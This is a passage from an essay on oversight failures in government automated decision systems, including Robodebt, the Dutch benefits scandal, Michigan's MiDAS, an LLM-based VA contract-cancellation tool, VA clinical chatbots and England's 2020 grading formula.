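The Dutch tax administration also received warnings. In 2017 the national ombudsman criticized its treatment of several hundred families, and one of its own lawyers advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors set the advice aside. The country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and changed its position only in October 2019, after a parents' lawyer, two members of parliament and journalists had kept pursuing the case.

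In Michigan, claimants and their lawyers drew attention to the problem. Some sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency ended its fully automated fraud findings that August. This was quicker than in the other two countries. But reviewing the old cases took until 2017, and a court did not give final approval to a $20 million settlement until 2024.

### The tool that picked contracts at Veterans Affairs

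The fourth case was by far the quickest to start. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), whose campaign was driving technologists out of government, sent software engineer Sahil Lavingia to VA on March 17, 2025. He had no experience in government or health care. The next day he wrote a program to find contracts VA could do without, which he labeled "munchable." An executive order had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts, and VA had about 76,000.

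The program gave a large language model roughly the first 2,500 words of each contract and told it to spare direct patient care. Lavingia's instructions didn't explain how VA works or which contracts the law requires, and the model marked a core part of the department's own purchasing system as "munchable." In a separate analysis of the prompts, ProPublica found that the model had also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Anyone who sorted the list by value would have noticed the identical figures, and public databases had the correct values.

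The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. VA later canceled some of them, including one for maintaining a gene sequencer used in cancer research. Lavingia acknowledged the mistakes, said VA staff had corrected the values that were wrong, and told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He and VA both said people had reviewed every contract before VA canceled it. The department also said employees could stop a cancellation they thought would hurt veterans, according to Fierce Healthcare's *VA terminates 585 'non-mission-critical or duplicative' contracts*.

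VA's inspector general has since described one of the department's contract reviews. On February 21, 2025, almost four weeks before the tool existed, officials received 1,049 contract actions and had less than 11 hours to review them, get approval and report back, according to *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026), from the commentary site Bureaucracy Times. A single team would have had about 38 seconds for each. Several offices shared the work, so they had more time per contract action, but some still didn't finish, and VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead anyway. Employees told ProPublica that they sometimes had little time to justify keeping a contract, in one case just a few hours. An internal email ProPublica obtained limited the justification to 255 characters.

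These conditions make the promise of human review less reassuring, but they don't show how carefully staff reviewed the tool's list a month later. Heckman (2026) reports in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews* that the inspector general also found that VA generally followed the rules for ending contracts, but a contracting officer can follow those rules even when someone else has chosen the wrong contract to end.

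It is also unclear how much the tool mattered. The inspector general examined 2,210 contract actions and found that VA had terminated 435 for convenience, meaning the government decided it was better off without them. Officials reported no negative impact, according to *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year* (Mordowanec, 2026). Nobody has published how many of the 435 were on Lavingia's list, or how many VA would have kept without it. The number of veterans harmed, if any, is unknown.

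Congress had trouble learning even basic facts. VA first reported ending $120.9 billion worth of contracts, but the inspector general put the total at $1.1 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*). One contract that VA had valued at more than $21 billion was worth about $74 million. Bureaucracy Times attributes these errors to a faulty tracking dashboard and to officials who didn't know contracting terms, and doesn't mention the AI tool. VA sent Congress a corrected list in April 2026, eleven months after the wrong one.

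The public learned about the tool because a source gave ProPublica the code and the list of flagged contracts. ProPublica published its article in June 2025, less than three months after Lavingia started. A week later Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King wrote to the inspector general asking for an investigation of the cancellations (Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, 2025), and they received an answer fifteen months later.

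### The four cases compared

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | MiDAS | VA contract tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | About 16 months from budget announcement to full launch | Gradual, with the risk model in use from 2013 | About two years of development | One day |
| Who had authority | Ministers and the human services department | Tax administration, under a strict law | State unemployment agency | DOGE and VA leaders; many staff couldn't tell who decided |
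| Check removed or weakened | Staff inquiries with employers | Judgment about each family's circumstances | An examiner's decision on intent | Reading whole contracts, with time to defend them |
| Who raised the alarm | Government lawyers, recipients, a tribunal member | Parents' lawyer, ombudsman, in-house lawyer, politicians, journalists | Claimants and their lawyers | A source who gave the code to journalists |
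| Time until the practice ended | Over three years from full launch | About six years | 22 months | Not known |
| Harm | Unlawful debts for about 433,000 people | More than 40,000 parents recognized as victims | About 44,000 wrong fraud findings | Not known |
| Machine learning | No | Partly | No | Yes |

The harm figures measure different things. In Michigan, a person could have more than one fraud finding, and the Dutch total depends on who applied for compensation. None measures how badly people suffered. The Australian royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

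### Chatbots in VA hospitals

VA is a good place to check whether oversight grows with adoption. It listed 40 AI uses in 2023 and 229 in 2024, GAO's Carol Harris told Congress (Harris (2025), in *Veterans Affairs*). It also gives its medical staff two general-purpose chatbots, VA GPT and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, and lets them enter patient information.

The department's inspector general examined these chatbots in its *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use* (2026). An internal forum for discussing VA GPT had 10,997 active users over 90 days. Staff had shared 135 prompts, or instructions for the chatbots, through an internal app. Of these, 79 were clinical, mostly for writing notes about patients. VA did not centrally evaluate the prompts or the chatbots' responses.

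VA applied safeguards to Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to appointments and drafts the notes, because it had classified the product as high-impact. It had not classified the chatbots that way, although staff were using them for much the same job. VA's AI leaders compared the chatbots to a search engine, but the inspectors rejected the comparison because chatbots write new text, which may end up in a patient's record, instead of finding existing pages. VA's good performance at the April 2026 deadline didn't cover the chatbots, so it was a little less impressive than it seemed.

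The inspectors also searched the system in which VA staff report medical errors and near misses. It receives about 180,000 reports a year, and they found none that mentioned AI. This is an extreme case of agency B's problem. The reporting form had no category for AI, and VA had no way to tell which records a chatbot had helped to write. In a study of AI-written clinical notes that the inspectors cite, 1.5 percent of sentences contained invented information, and 44 percent of those inventions could have affected a patient's diagnosis or care if nobody had corrected them. That is six or seven serious errors per 1,000 sentences. VA's chatbots may make such errors more or less often, but they have thousands of users, so it is very unlikely that they made none.

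Speed did displace oversight in this case, according to the leaders, who told the inspectors that they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they considered impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level." Staff at VA's National Center for Patient Safety had tried to get involved but reported only one meeting. The department had the ability to oversee AI, since it tested and monitored Ambient AI Scribe, but it had not applied that ability to the chatbots. The review identified a risk but did not report that a chatbot had harmed any patient.

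The inspectors themselves used Copilot Chat to go through interviews and documents. They worked from prompts that colleagues had evaluated, and they checked the output against the original material before relying on it. Overseers can evidently adopt AI while keeping the kind of checks the hospitals lacked.

### Failures that people caught early

VA's inspector general warned the department before issuing a final report. The review began on October 14, 2025, and stopped for more than three weeks because of a government shutdown, but the office published a warning on January 15, 2026, in VA OIG's *Review of VHA’s Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). VHA is the Veterans Health Administration, VA's medical arm. VA then gave patient safety staff a place on the subcommittee that assesses AI, and they began working to add AI to the error reporting form.

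This was possible because an independent office had access to VA's records and was allowed to publish before it had finished. But the correction is far from complete. VA aims to carry out the recommendations by April 2027, and its staff may have several newer chatbots by then.

A better example is England, where the government reversed a fast deployment almost at once. It cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic, which left the exam regulator, Ofqual, about five months to find another way to produce grades. Ofqual used a statistical formula, not machine learning, to combine each school's past results with teachers' rankings of their students. Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on August 13. The formula had lowered about 39 percent of the grades that teachers had recommended. A bright student at a school with poor past results could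 lose a grade because of how earlier students had done.

Four days later, after protests across the country, the government and Ofqual dropped the formula and used the teachers' grades instead. Some students had already lost their preferred university places, but the mistake didn't last for years. Officials had gone ahead with the formula even though critics, including a parliamentary committee, had raised concerns about fairness before the results came out.

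The affected students had several advantages over people who received Robodebt letters. They all got their results on the same day, so they could see that the problem was widespread. They could compare their results with the grades their teachers had recommended, which the government already had and could use as replacements. University places were filling up, so officials couldn't wait for a long inquiry. Welfare recipients got their letters one at a time over several years, and many assumed they had made a mistake.

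An agency can create some of these conditions deliberately by keeping the old process running, telling people when AI has contributed to a decision, and publishing how many decisions it reverses. American rules on notice, however, have loosened. According to *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026), the budget office's 2024 memorandum required agencies to give the public plain-language notice of AI systems affecting their rights or safety. The 2025 replacement instead encourages agencies to seek feedback, but people can hardly give useful feedback on a system they don't know about.

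### Whether speed caused the failures

Introducing systems slowly didn't prevent the worst cases. Michigan spent about two years developing MiDAS, and Australia fully launched Robodebt more than a year after announcing it. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to test the averaging method on real cases or to act on the legal advice. For the VA contract tool, however, an engineer with another week could have read some of the contracts and compared their values with public records.

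The speed at which a system makes decisions also affects how many people are exposed to an uncorrected mistake. Suppose officials ignore a valid warning for a year. At the rate before Robodebt, they would process about 20,000 people's cases in that time. At Robodebt's peak rate, they would process just over a million. Ignoring the warning would affect about fifty times as many people, even though automation didn't make officials any more likely to ignore it. An agency that handles cases fifty times as fast has to correct its mistakes fifty times as fast to keep the number of people affected the same.

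Ignored warnings and weak appeals explain better than a hurried launch why the three benefit scandals lasted so long. In each, people outside the program found the fault, and those in charge had reasons not to believe them, such as promised savings or a reputation for being tough on fraud. NASA engineers came to accept damage because earlier flights had landed safely. Benefit officials had an even weaker sign of trouble, because someone who pays a false debt looks just like someone who owed the money.

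This is a judgment about a handful of notorious cases, and cases chosen because they failed can't show how often anything leads to failure. Suppose a researcher finds ten failed systems, seven introduced quickly and three slowly. If agencies introduced 700 systems quickly and 300 slowly, 1 percent of each group failed, and speed made no difference. If they introduced 100 quickly and 900 slowly, 7 percent of the quick group and 0.3 percent of the slow group failed, and speed looks very dangerous.

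The same problem affects the conclusion about warnings. Officials probably also ignore warnings about many systems that turn out to work well, but royal commissions don't investigate those systems. Random audits, which the inventories also need, would help here if auditors looked as hard for faults in systems that nobody has complained about as in those that have drawn complaints.
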